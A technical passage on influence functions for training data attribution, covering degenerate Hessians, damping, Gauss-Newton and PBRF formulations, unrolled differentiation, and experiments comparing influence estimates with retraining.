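Rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights, as described earlier, gives one flat direction per hidden unit. Swapping two units also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it adds no flat direction because the predictions generally change as the weights move from the original point to the swapped one.

Duplicated units create flat directions. If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, the network's output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the loss.

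If a ReLU unit is dead, meaning it outputs zero on every training example, its incoming and outgoing weights don't affect the training loss. Unlike rescaling, changing these weights can change the network's predictions on new inputs, because a new input may switch the unit on. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights don't affect the network's output on any input.

The earlier counting argument, that surplus parameters produce zeros in the Gauss-Newton matrix, can't explain the bulk near zero in general. Arjevani points out that the bulk persists when examples far outnumber parameters. The argument doesn't apply to the language model above either. Each token can add up to 8,191 to the matrix's rank, so the 10 million tokens in the measurement could in principle constrain the model's 168 million parameters many times over.

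Arjevani separates the flat directions that come from symmetries of the whole loss, such as rescaling, from those that don't. His count concerns a three-layer ReLU network with h inputs, two hidden layers of width h and one output. It assumes that the weights and biases of the second hidden layer are all positive. The Gauss-Newton matrix then has at least the following numbers of zero eigenvalues:

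| Width | Parameters | Zero eigenvalues | From symmetry | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h | (2h + 1)(h + 1) | h(h + 2) | 2h | h² |
| 10 | 231 | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| 100 | 20,301 | 10,200 | 200 | 10,000 |

The other directions arise because the units in the second hidden layer are always active. Their inputs come from ReLU units and can't be negative, so with positive weights and biases the layer is linear. Only the product of its weight matrix with the output weights then affects the predictions, as in Model A. Each of the h columns of the weight matrix can change in h − 1 independent directions without changing this product. The biases add another h directions, for a total of h².

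The Hessian has the same number of zero eigenvalues at the global minima of one regression problem that Arjevani studies. At parameters that are not minima, at least h(h − 1) of its eigenvalues are still zero, and generically none of these come from symmetry. Very small networks can be misleading because symmetry can explain most of their zero eigenvalues. For example, the two-cloud classifier without biases has 12 parameters and 8 zero eigenvalues, and symmetry explains 6 of the 8.

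These h² directions leave the output unchanged for every input, so a pseudo-inverse can handle them just as it handles rescaling. But the count depends on ReLU and the positive weights. When Arjevani replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative, the extra zero eigenvalues of the Hessian disappeared.

Adding the same number to every class score doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Under cross-entropy loss, the Hessian therefore has at least as many zero eigenvalues as the last hidden layer has units, whatever the activation function. In the 168-million-parameter language model, that is at least 1,024.

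Attention layers add more flat directions because the value and output matrices in a standard attention head affect the result only through their product. With 12 layers of 16 heads, each 64 wide, this gives 12 × 16 × 64² = 786,432 flat directions by our count. Together, the two symmetries account for about 0.5% of the parameters, and the query and key matrices could add at most about as much again. Known symmetries therefore make this model's Gauss-Newton matrix singular, but they explain very little of its long tail.

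### Negative eigenvalues

Negative eigenvalues appear, as noted earlier, when training stops away from a minimum. Even an exact symmetry can produce one there. Suppose the loss stays constant as the parameters move along a curve w(t). Differentiating L(w(t)) twice gives

ẇᵀHẇ = −∇L·ẅ,

where ẇ is the velocity along the curve and ẅ the acceleration. At a stationary point the right-hand side is zero. Anywhere else, its sign depends on whether the curve bends with the gradient or against it.

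This explains the eigenvalue of −0.74 that Model A had at a = 2 and b = 0.55. Every prediction stays the same along the curve ab = 1.1, but the curvature of the loss along the curve's tangent is about −0.72. On the other side of the valley, at b = 0.45, the corresponding curvature is positive. A negative eigenvalue of this kind results only from how we write the model. Other negative eigenvalues mark directions in which the loss really would fall, and we can't distinguish the two kinds from the eigenvalue alone.

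Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in their language model's Hessian both before and after Adam's rescaling. After rescaling, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at batch size 64, and much larger at batch size 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the layers that feed the hidden units of the transformer's feedforward blocks.

They suspect that nearly dead units are the cause. Adam divides by a running average of gradient sizes, which is almost zero for such units, so a small curvature becomes a huge one. If they are right, the same direction can look almost flat in one set of coordinates and extremely steep in another. An eigenvalue that is exactly zero, however, stays zero when the parameters are rescaled.

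Granziol and Juarev report extremely large negative eigenvalues for the 120-billion-parameter model. They take this as a sign that the model has not memorised the Wikipedia text used in the test, and suggest a possible link to hallucination. A simpler explanation is that the parameters were never a minimum of the loss on this text. Granziol and Juarev call the plot only indicative because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data.

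Methods that need nonnegative eigenvalues have to change the Hessian. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), for instance, uses the Hessian's square root, so it first adds the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue to every eigenvalue.

### What a numerical zero can hide

A computed eigenvalue of zero may come from a loss that is exactly flat, a loss that grows like w⁴, or a curvature too small to measure. As the two small models showed, the response to reweighting can be finite in the flat case, infinite in the quartic case, and finite but very large when the curvature is tiny.

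ReLU networks add another possible source of error, because automatic differentiation ignores the curvature created by kinks. Arjevani gives the example of max(0, x − w) with x drawn from a standard Gaussian. For almost every x, the second derivative with respect to w is zero, so averaging it over any number of samples also gives zero. But the function's expected value over x is smooth in w, and its second derivative at w = 0 is about 0.40.

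Meterez and colleagues tested directly whether the loss behaves like a quadratic. They replaced the loss at a checkpoint with a quadratic approximation based on the Gauss-Newton matrix, continued training on that, and evaluated the resulting parameters on the real network. When they started 90% of the way through training, the approximation predicted the decrease in loss to within 10% for another 8.4% to 10% of the token budget (only 10% remained). When they started halfway through, it stayed that accurate for at most 1.9% of the budget. A quadratic therefore describes the loss well late in training along the path the optimiser takes, but the test provides little evidence about directions in which the optimiser barely moves.

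The local learning coefficient aims at the remaining ambiguity. The estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient* draws parameters w near the trained ones ŵ from a distribution that favours low loss, with a setting β for how strongly it does so. It then calculates

λ̂ = β · (average of L(w) − L(ŵ)).

We can work out what a single direction contributes if we ignore the extra pull that keeps the samples close to ŵ. A quadratic loss contributes ½ however small its curvature, a quartic loss contributes ¼, and an exactly flat direction contributes nothing. When a small quadratic term accompanies a quartic one, the answer depends on β:

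| Loss along the direction | β = 100 | β = 10,000 | β = 10,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.005w² + w⁴ | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.005w² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At low β the samples spread far enough that the quartic term dominates, and at high β they stay close enough for the small curvature to matter. An estimate therefore describes the loss at the scale set by β, while an eigenvalue describes it only in the limit of infinitesimal steps.

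Murfet and colleagues estimated a learning coefficient of 0.56 for their ReLU network, whereas a regular model with 21 parameters would have a coefficient of 10.5. Each direction with positive curvature adds ½ to the coefficient, so an estimate this low allows only one such direction at the most degenerate true parameters. *The Local Learning Coefficient* has since applied its estimator to linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

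The coefficient is a single number for the whole neighbourhood, so it doesn't show which directions are flat. Two quartic directions contribute as much as one quadratic direction. To separate them, we could subtract half the rank of H, and any remainder would have to come from directions in which the loss grows more slowly than a quadratic. This requires knowing the rank, but in the language model that Meterez and colleagues measured, most of the eigenvalues lie beyond the range in which they compared the tails.

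## Damping since 2017: what the modified formula computes

When Koh and Liang moved from logistic regression to a convolutional network, they could no longer rely on the Hessian H being positive definite. They replaced H with H + δI, where δ is a positive number and I is the identity matrix. This change, known as damping, adds δ to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. Bae and colleagues write that the aim was to make the matrix positive definite. If H has negative eigenvalues, δ must exceed the magnitude of the most negative one. If H is singular but has no negative eigenvalues, any positive δ makes H + δI invertible.

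Published values of δ usually refer to the loss averaged over n examples. The formulas below use the total loss L, so we have to multiply those values by n. For example, a damping of 0.001 for a network trained on 6,000 images becomes δ = 6.

### Damping as a filter

In terms of the eigenvectors, the damped formula is

IF_δ(i, φ) = −Σⱼ (vⱼ·∇φ)(vⱼ·∇ℓᵢ) / (λⱼ + δ).

Each term equals the classical one multiplied by λⱼ/(λⱼ + δ). This fraction is 0.99 if λⱼ is a hundred times δ, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.01 if λⱼ is a hundredth of δ. Damping therefore hardly affects directions with eigenvalues well above δ. Along directions with eigenvalues well below δ, the formula multiplies the gradients by about 1/δ, so eigenvalues of zero and 0.000001 give nearly the same result.

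Damping solves the numerical problem from the earlier example with eigenvalues 10 and 0.000001, where a gradient error of 0.00001 added a spurious −1 to a true influence of −0.1. With δ = 0.001, the spurious part shrinks to −0.001 and the true part barely changes. But if the 0.00001 had been a real gradient, the −1 would have been a real influence, and damping would have shrunk it equally.

How much damping removes in a large network depends on how the gradients are distributed over the weakly curved directions. Meterez and colleagues found that the terms (vᵢ·∇L)²/λᵢ decline very slowly in their language model. By our calculation, if their power laws for the Gauss-Newton matrix, with an exponent of 0.15 for these terms, continued through all 168 million directions, setting δ to the 10-millionth largest eigenvalue would remove about four fifths of the sum of these terms. So we can't assume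 that a small δ removes only noise.

When δ is very large, H + δI is almost δI, and the formula approaches −∇φ·∇ℓᵢ/δ, a scaled dot product of two gradients. TracIn, another attribution method, sums such dot products over checkpoints saved during training, weighted by the learning rate. Increasing δ therefore moves the estimate from the classical formula towards one that ignores curvature. Koh and Liang's experiment with handwritten 1s and 7s showed that ignoring curvature can reverse the sign of an influence. A large δ also makes every estimate small, but this does not in itself lower the LDS, which depends only on ranks.

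Negative eigenvalues cause trouble when δ is too small. With the three-point data, Model A at a = 2 and b = 0.55 has a Hessian eigenvalue of −0.74. Raising δ from 0.7 to 0.8 changes the factor for this direction from about −25 to about 17, so a slight change in δ flips the sign of a large term.

### Why the Gauss-Newton matrix replaced the Hessian

The loss on an example depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs f. Applying the chain rule twice splits its Hessian into two parts:

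∇²ℓᵢ = JᵢᵀQᵢJᵢ + Σₖ (∂ℓᵢ/∂fₖ)∇²fₖ.

Jᵢ contains the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and Qᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix G is the sum of the first parts over all examples. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) describe replacing H with G as linearising the network, because the second part vanishes when the outputs are linear in the parameters.

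Squared error and cross-entropy are convex functions of the outputs, so neither Qᵢ nor G has negative eigenvalues. G + δI is therefore invertible for every positive δ. In Model A, G is S·vvᵀ, and the eigenvalue of −0.74 comes entirely from the part that G omits.

G is also easier to compute because it needs only first derivatives. For these losses it equals the Fisher information matrix under the model's own predicted distribution, so we can estimate it by drawing labels from the model and averaging the outer products of the resulting gradients. EK-FAC and similar layer-by-layer approximations build on this estimate.

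Many attribution methods use the similarly named but different empirical Fisher matrix, which sums ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ with the actual training labels. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that it is a worse substitute for the Hessian, because it equals the Hessian only if the exponential of the negative loss is linear in the parameters. In Model A, the empirical Fisher matrix is Σ rᵢ²xᵢ²·vvᵀ. With the three-point data, every residual is 1 or −1, so this matrix happens to equal G. If all the residuals were a tenth as large, the true influence of each example on c would also be a tenth as large. The estimate from the pseudo-inverse of the empirical Fisher matrix would instead be ten times larger, because the matrix would shrink by a factor of 100 and the gradient only by a factor of 10.

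The Gauss-Newton substitution omits the residual part of the Hessian, so the formula gives a moderate, finite influence even where that part produces an infinite response like Model B's.

### The damped answer depends on how the function is written

We can now apply damping to Model A, y = abx, in which only the product c = ab affects the predictions. The undamped pseudo-inverse gave the right response of c at every minimum except the centre. With damping, the equation for the parameter movement t is

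(S·vvᵀ + δI)t = rᵢxᵢv.

Its solution is t = rᵢxᵢv/(S|v|² + δ), and since c changes at the rate v·t, the damped response is

∂c/∂ωᵢ = rᵢxᵢ|v|²/(S|v|² + δ), with |v|² = a² + b².

Unlike the true response, rᵢxᵢ/S, the damped response depends on a and b separately. The table shows the factor multiplying rᵢxᵢ when S = 10. The first three rows all describe the function y = 0.01x.

| Parameters | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 | True value |
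| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = b = 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.1 |
| a = 1, b = 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.1 |
| a = 10, b = 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| a = b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

With δ = 1, two networks that make identical predictions on every input get influence estimates that differ by a factor of more than five. Lowering δ brings the estimates in the first three rows closer to the true values but doesn't change the estimate in the last row, because v is zero there.

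In Model A, damping shrinks the influence of every example on c by the same factor, so it preserves the ranking of the examples. In a network with two such units, damping can change the ranking. Take y = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ and suppose that each training example uses only one of the inputs, with S = 10 for both. Example P has rx = 2 on the first input and example Q has rx = 1 on the second, so their true influences on c₁ + c₂ are 0.2 and 0.1. If the first unit has weights 0.1 and 0.1 and the second has 1 and 0.01, damping with δ = 1 gives 0.033 for P and 0.091 for Q, which reverses the order. Rescaling the first unit's weights to 1 and 0.01 changes no prediction, but it raises P's damped influence to 0.18 and restores the correct order.

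Every hidden unit in a ReLU network allows the same rescaling. A damped estimate therefore depends on the particular weights that training found, and two networks with the same outputs can have different estimates.

### The question a damped formula answers exactly

One defence of damping is that the damped formula solves a slightly different problem. If ŵ is a minimum, adding δI to the Hessian has the same effect as adding the penalty ½δ|w − ŵ|² to the training loss before reweighting the example. This penalty pulls the parameters towards ŵ, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero and is already part of H if training used it.

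Bae and colleagues extend this idea to networks that have not finished training. Let fⱼ(w) be the network's output on training example j. They replace the loss on that example with its Bregman divergence from the present output:

Dⱼ(w) = ℓⱼ(w) − ℓⱼ(ŵ) − ∇_f ℓⱼ(ŵ)·(fⱼ(w) − fⱼ(ŵ)).

This subtracts the part of the loss that is linear in the output. For squared error, Dⱼ is ½(fⱼ(w) − fⱼ(ŵ))², as though the network's own predictions had replaced the labels. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) then gives the parameters that minimise

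Σⱼ Dⱼ(w) − ε·ℓᵢ(w) + ½δ|w − ŵ|²,

where ε = 1 corresponds to deleting example i. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data near their present values, the second raises the loss on the deleted example, and the third keeps the parameters near their present values.

At ε = 0 the solution is exactly ŵ, even if training stopped early, because no Dⱼ can be negative and all of them are zero at ŵ. The slope of each Dⱼ with respect to the output is also zero at ŵ, so the second part of the chain-rule formula is zero and the Gauss-Newton matrix G is the exact Hessian of the first term. The implicit function theorem therefore applies for every positive δ, however degenerate the original loss is, and gives (G + δI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ as the derivative of the PBRF with respect to ε.

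To find out how far this question is from retraining, Bae and colleagues moved from one to the other in steps. They first retrained from the original starting values without the example, then from the trained parameters, then with the proximity penalty, and then with the Bregman divergences in place of the losses. Finally, they linearised the problem and solved it approximately with LiSSA, an iterative solver. They did this for 20 random examples per setting and measured how far each step moved the outputs on the training data:

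| Model and data | Starting point | Proximity penalty | Unfinished training | Linearisation | Solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
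| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Only the last two columns measure the formula's error in approximating the PBRF, and these errors are mostly tiny. The second column, the part due to damping, ranges from almost nothing for AlexNet to a size comparable with the other two main gaps for ResNet-20. These sizes depend partly on the order of the steps, since each step starts from the result of the previous one.

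The predicted changes in test loss also match the PBRF more closely than they match retraining. On MNIST, their Pearson correlation with the PBRF was between 0.81 and 0.99 for five architectures, while their correlation with retraining from the original starting values was between −0.55 and 0.45.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks accurately estimate a different quantity from the one they were meant to estimate. We think the evidence supports this for single deletions, but the accuracy comes partly from the damping itself, because a larger δ holds the parameters closer to ŵ, where a linear approximation works better. In the limit, the parameters do not move at all, and the formula is exact but useless. In their tests, stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. The linearisation error also rose sharply when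 they removed a larger share of the data, and the LDS typically removes half.

They also tried a fairer form of retraining that doesn't use the PBRF. They continued training from the trained parameters twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference, which cancels the effect of training for longer. On four datasets, the correlation between influence estimates and actual changes in test loss was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with between 0.05 and 0.44 for ordinary continued training. So the formula does predict something about real training runs, provided that both runs start from the trained parameters.

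The PBRF is a good enough substitute for some uses. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of their training images, then ranked all the images by each one's influence on its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking uncovered over 80% of the mislabelled images, and the influence function approximated the PBRF with less computation. This use tolerates errors in the weights because every direction contributes with the same sign to an example's influence on itself, so a wrong weight for one direction can't reverse the sign of the total.

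### Differentiating through training

The PBRF still involves an artificial penalty. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* instead builds on unrolled differentiation, which treats the final parameters as the result of the sequence of gradient steps taken in training and differentiates through the whole sequence with respect to the weight on one example.

Suppose that training starts at ŵ, takes steps of size η, and stays in a region where H is constant. If x_k is the movement after k steps per unit of extra weight on example i, then

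x_{k+1} = x_k − η(Hx_k + ∇ℓᵢ).

Each step adds −η∇ℓᵢ to the parameter change caused by the example, while the curvature reverses part of the change accumulated so far. For small steps and a total training time τ = ηK, the total change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is −(1 − e^(−τλ))/λ times the example's gradient along that eigenvector.

This is the factor that we met earlier as a remedy for tiny eigenvalues, and at λ = 0 it equals −τ. If we choose δ = 1/τ, the damped filter 1/(λ + δ) gives the same value at λ = 0 and nearly the same for large λ. Leaving out the common minus sign, the three filters for τ = 1,000 and δ = 0.001 are:

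| Eigenvalue λ | Inverse, 1/λ | Damped, 1/(λ + δ) | Unrolled, (1 − e^(−τλ))/λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 500 | 632 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 0 | undefined | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| −0.001 | −1,000 | undefined | 1,718 |
| −0.01 | −100 | −111 | 2,200,000 |

For non-negative eigenvalues, the unrolled filter is at least as large as the damped one and at most 30% larger. Damping therefore gives roughly the same answer as continuing training for a time 1/δ, which is the best argument for damping that we know of.

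The two filters behave differently for negative eigenvalues. The unrolled filter always has the right sign, because gradient descent moves downhill on the reweighted loss whatever the curvature. However, it grows exponentially, so the parameters would soon leave the region where H is constant.

Training time also explains part of the strange behaviour in Model A. Gradient descent changes c at a rate proportional to |v|², so a network with a = b = 0.1 responds more slowly than one with a = 1 and b = 0.01. After a training time of τ = 1 with S = 10, the factors are 0.018 and 0.100, close to the damped values of 0.017 and 0.091 for δ = 1. The damped formula's dependence on a and b is therefore nearly right for the result of a short training run, though wrong for the response of the new best fit.

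Ma and Nyarko (2025) turn this argument into a method in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*. They continue training for T steps with slightly more weight on an example, do the same with slightly less weight, and compare the two networks' outputs. Negative curvature can make these runs unstable, so the method also adds damping. As T grows, the result approaches the estimate given by the damped inverse. A larger δ makes the runs more stable but moves that estimate further from the one the undamped inverse would give.

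On a small network trained on MNIST, the scores rose steeply up to about 200 steps and then levelled off. At the best-performing step size, 0.03, 200 steps amount to a training time of 6. By the matching rule, stopping there acts like a damping of about 0.17 on the average loss, far more than most of the defaults discussed below. At least in this test, adding more of the weakly curved directions improved the scores little.

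*Distributional Training Data Attribution* derives influence functions as a limit of unrolled differentiation without assuming a convex loss. It studies the distribution of models that training can produce, so an influence estimate from one trained network describes one run out of many. Averaging the estimates over runs predicts the change in the average output. LDS experiments with several seeds per subset measure the same change.

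Dropping convexity doesn't remove the problem of singular Hessians. As τ grows, the unrolled filter approaches 1/λ for positive eigenvalues, but for a zero eigenvalue it equals τ, which grows without bound. The limit exists only if the example's gradient has no component along the flat direction. That direction then contributes zero at every τ, and the limit agrees with the pseudo-inverse. The same condition made Model A solvable away from its centre.

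Model B doesn't meet this condition. Gradient descent on w⁴ approaches the minimum so slowly that the curvature falls as 1.5/τ. If we differentiate through this run, the response to a tilt approaches −0.4τ. This response is finite for any actual training run but has no limit as τ grows, as we would expect from a minimum whose position has an infinite derivative. Unrolling therefore gives a sensible answer for a stated training time, but an example's influence in such a direction is undefined without one.

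### How researchers choose δ

The defaults vary a lot. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, collected the following values from the original papers:

| Method | Default damping |
| --- | --- |
| Influence function with an explicit inverse | 0.00001 |
| Influence function with conjugate gradients | 0.01 |
| Influence function with LiSSA | 0.001 |
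| LoGra (compressed gradients) | 0.001 |
| TRAK (randomly projected gradients) | 0 |

The methods in the first three rows are meant to compute the same quantity, but their default damping values differ by up to a factor of 1,000. TRAK can omit damping because it first projects the gradients onto a few hundred random directions, leaving a much smaller matrix that is easier to invert.

The effective damping may differ from the nominal δ. LiSSA builds up the inverse as gradient descent builds up its movement, so stopping it early has the same effect as stopping training early. Bae and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this adds implicit damping. With the defaults that Wang and colleagues list for LiSSA (1,000 iterations and a scaling of 5), we calculate that the factor for an exactly flat direction is about 181, rather than the 1,000 that a damping of 0.001 implies. This corresponds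 to an effective damping of about 0.0055 in that direction.

Wang and colleagues tested several attribution methods on a digit classifier, an image classifier and GPT-2, with 50 retrained models for each LDS. In one test, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions computed with conjugate gradients. The best damping differed between datasets and models. Wang and colleagues also explained why TRAK's LDS can fall when it keeps more directions. More directions bring the matrix closer to singular, so a damping that was large enough before becomes too small. With a well-chosen δ, keeping more directions improved the LDS.

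Ordinary tuning would mean retraining the model on dozens of subsets for the LDS, which defeats the purpose of an influence function. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a rule that needs only the trained model. For an observable φ and the empirical Fisher matrix F, they calculate

tₖ = ∇φᵀ(F + δI)⁻ᵏF∇φ for k = 1, 2 and 3,

and from these the indicator

ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃).

They average ξ over some test examples and choose the δ that brings the average closest to 0.5.

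In the eigenbasis of F, ξ is the average of the filter values 1/(λⱼ + δ) divided by their root mean square, with more weight on the directions that matter for φ. It is close to 1 when the filter values are nearly equal across these directions, as they are for very large δ, and close to zero when a few nearly flat directions get far larger values than the rest. The rule is thus an attempt to compromise between ignoring the curvature and letting the flattest directions dominate.

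The theory only partly supports the rule. Wang and colleagues prove that more damping raises a smoothed version of the LDS when ξ is smaller than a second quantity. Computing that quantity requires retraining, so they replace it with the constant 0.5, which worked in their experiments, though 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. Across six combinations of data, model and projection, the rule generally did much better than no damping and often came close to the best δ. They also tried setting δ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues, but none of the five quantiles worked consistently.

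Other experiments found less sensitivity. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that their layer-by-layer Gauss-Newton method worked reasonably well on diffusion models (image generators that learn to remove noise) with any sufficiently small damping, although TRAK often failed completely if the damping was too small. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) varies the damping from 0.005 to 0.1 for a small network on two image datasets. Its method, which adds a term for interactions between examples, gave nearly constant results, and ordinary influence functions were somewhat less stable. But this range covers only a factor of 20 and lies mostly above the one in which Wang and colleagues saw the LDS triple. Heo and colleagues used 0.01 to predict the effects of removing groups of examples and 0.5 to select training data, even though the two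 experiments involved similar networks.

### In what sense damping is ad hoc

The form of the damped formula is well justified because it is the exact derivative of a well-posed problem and closely approximates a training run of finite length. If someone decides in advance to estimate how the network would respond to another τ units of gradient descent, that choice of τ sets δ = 1/τ.

In practice, hardly anyone derives the damping δ from the training time. The multilayer network that Bae and colleagues trained on a tenth of MNIST took about 47,000 steps, and they searched over learning rates from 0.001 to 1. The training time (steps times learning rate) was therefore between 47 and 47,000, which implies a damping between 0.02 and 0.00002. Their value of 0.001 falls inside this range, but they used the same value for logistic regression, an autoencoder and four convolutional networks. When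 researchers choose δ to maximise the LDS, δ becomes a fitted parameter, and the score no longer tests the derivation alone.

The identity matrix is a second arbitrary choice. It penalises a movement of 0.1 equally in every parameter, which suits plain gradient descent. Adam takes larger steps in some parameters than in others, so the matching penalty would have to be weaker where its steps are larger. If we want an answer that depends only on the function the network computes, we would have to penalise changes in its outputs instead. The first term of the PBRF does this, but that term alone leaves the flat directions undetermined.

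Damping also can't supply missing information, such as the response of c at the centre of Model A. Kreer and colleagues' covariance method uses the loss at nearby parameters and might do better at such points. But it too needs a pull towards the trained parameters, and someone has to choose its strength γ.

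## Influence estimates tested against retraining, 2020 to 2026

If singular Hessians are the main reason influence estimates disagree with retraining, the disagreement should shrink when the Hessian becomes invertible. Only one experiment comes close to testing this, and it used a network small enough for the Hessian to be inverted exactly. Later experiments mostly took the damping as given and measured how much the estimates improve when the curvature is approximated more accurately. All damping values below refer to the average loss.

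### A small network with an exact Hessian

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, started with the Iris dataset, which contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. Their network had one hidden layer of five ReLU units and, by our count, 43 parameters. They trained it for 60,000 steps on the full dataset and chose the test flower with the highest loss. They then removed training examples one at a time, trained for another 7,500 steps from the trained parameters, and compared the changes in that flower's loss with the influence estimates. The comparison covered the top 16.6% of the training examples.

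The rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty λ|w|² on large weights. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and needed a damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51.

The drop to 0.51 may include the effects of damping and unfinished training as well as degeneracy, because weight decay changes several things at once. It adds 2λ to every eigenvalue, as damping would, but the retrained network has the same penalty, whereas damping appears only in the formula. Weight decay also removes flat directions that come from rescaling. In Model A, it selects the minimum with a = b and gives the valley floor a curvature of 4λ. If the network can separate the classes perfectly, cross-entropy without weight decay has no minimum at finite weights, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow.

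Basu and colleagues also compared the lengths of the predicted and actual parameter changes, which differed far more without weight decay. But in a flat valley of the loss, individual weights have no unique response, so the lengths can differ even when the predicted losses are right.

Influence estimates matched retraining less closely in larger networks. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation between the two from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. More weight decay helped in deep networks. In one case, raising it from 0.03 to 0.075 increased the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Replacing the exact inverse with a stochastic solver made little difference at this scale, though the difference was larger in deeper networks.

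They found that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, and suggested that this could explain the effect of depth because high curvature makes the linear approximation inaccurate. High curvature is nearly the opposite of degeneracy, but a network can have both. The largest eigenvalue doesn't determine how many others are close to zero, so these results don't show whether the deeper networks were also more degenerate.

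### The results on larger networks

For image classifiers, Basu and colleagues used the stochastic solver and retrained from the trained parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives their rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
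| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Weight decay improved the estimates for every network on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the estimates for three of the five networks were better without it. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that weight decay improves the estimates by removing the degeneracy. However, each correlation comes from one test image and only 40 training images, so a value below about 0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero, and even the reversal for ResNet-18 could be chance.

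For the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. It was high only for the training images with the largest estimated influence, and dropped sharply for those around the 30th percentile. This confirms the earlier suspicion that testing only the top examples makes the method look more accurate than it is.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. As a control, Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, and the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Each leave-one-out run received the same amount of extra training, so the supposed ground truth mostly measured the effect of training for longer. The low correlations on ImageNet are therefore weak evidence against the formula.

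### The re-examination in 2023

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. It found no significant effect of depth or width on the correlation and attributed the earlier trend to a lack of repetition. Weight decay still improved the estimates. Networks that learn a distribution for each weight instead of a single value did best on Iris, but this advantage disappeared on larger datasets.

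The new experiment differed from the original in more than the number of repeats. It used the 40 training examples with the highest loss, whereas Basu and colleagues had selected examples by influence, and it set the damping to 0.01. Most importantly, it calculated influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer. The class scores are linear in the last layer's weights, so the cross-entropy loss is convex in those weights however deep the network is. Restricting the test to the last layer leaves out most of the flat directions described earlier, including all those that involve a trade-off between layers. The result suggests that depth does little harm to last-layer estimates, but it doesn't refute the original finding for whole networks.

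On MNIST and CIFAR-10, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* reported much the same result as Basu and colleagues. Only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and the scores fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

The paper instead attributes the problem to the validation procedure. In one comparison, an Iris network and an MNIST network both had a rank correlation of about 0.85, but the estimated changes in loss resembled the actual ones only for Iris. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and neither does a high LDS. During retraining, the test loss of the Iris network settled smoothly, whereas that of the MNIST network jumped around, as if the network had left its original minimum. Removing one example changes the average loss by 1/150 of that example's loss on Iris but by only 1/60,000 on MNIST,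 so the randomness of training can hide the effect more easily on MNIST.

The paper concludes that a flawed test doesn't show whether influence estimates are right or wrong. More recent experiments avoid some of the other flaws by using the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

### How EK-FAC works

These experiments mostly use eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used it to calculate influence in language models with up to 50 billion parameters. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) derive EK-FAC in detail in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*.

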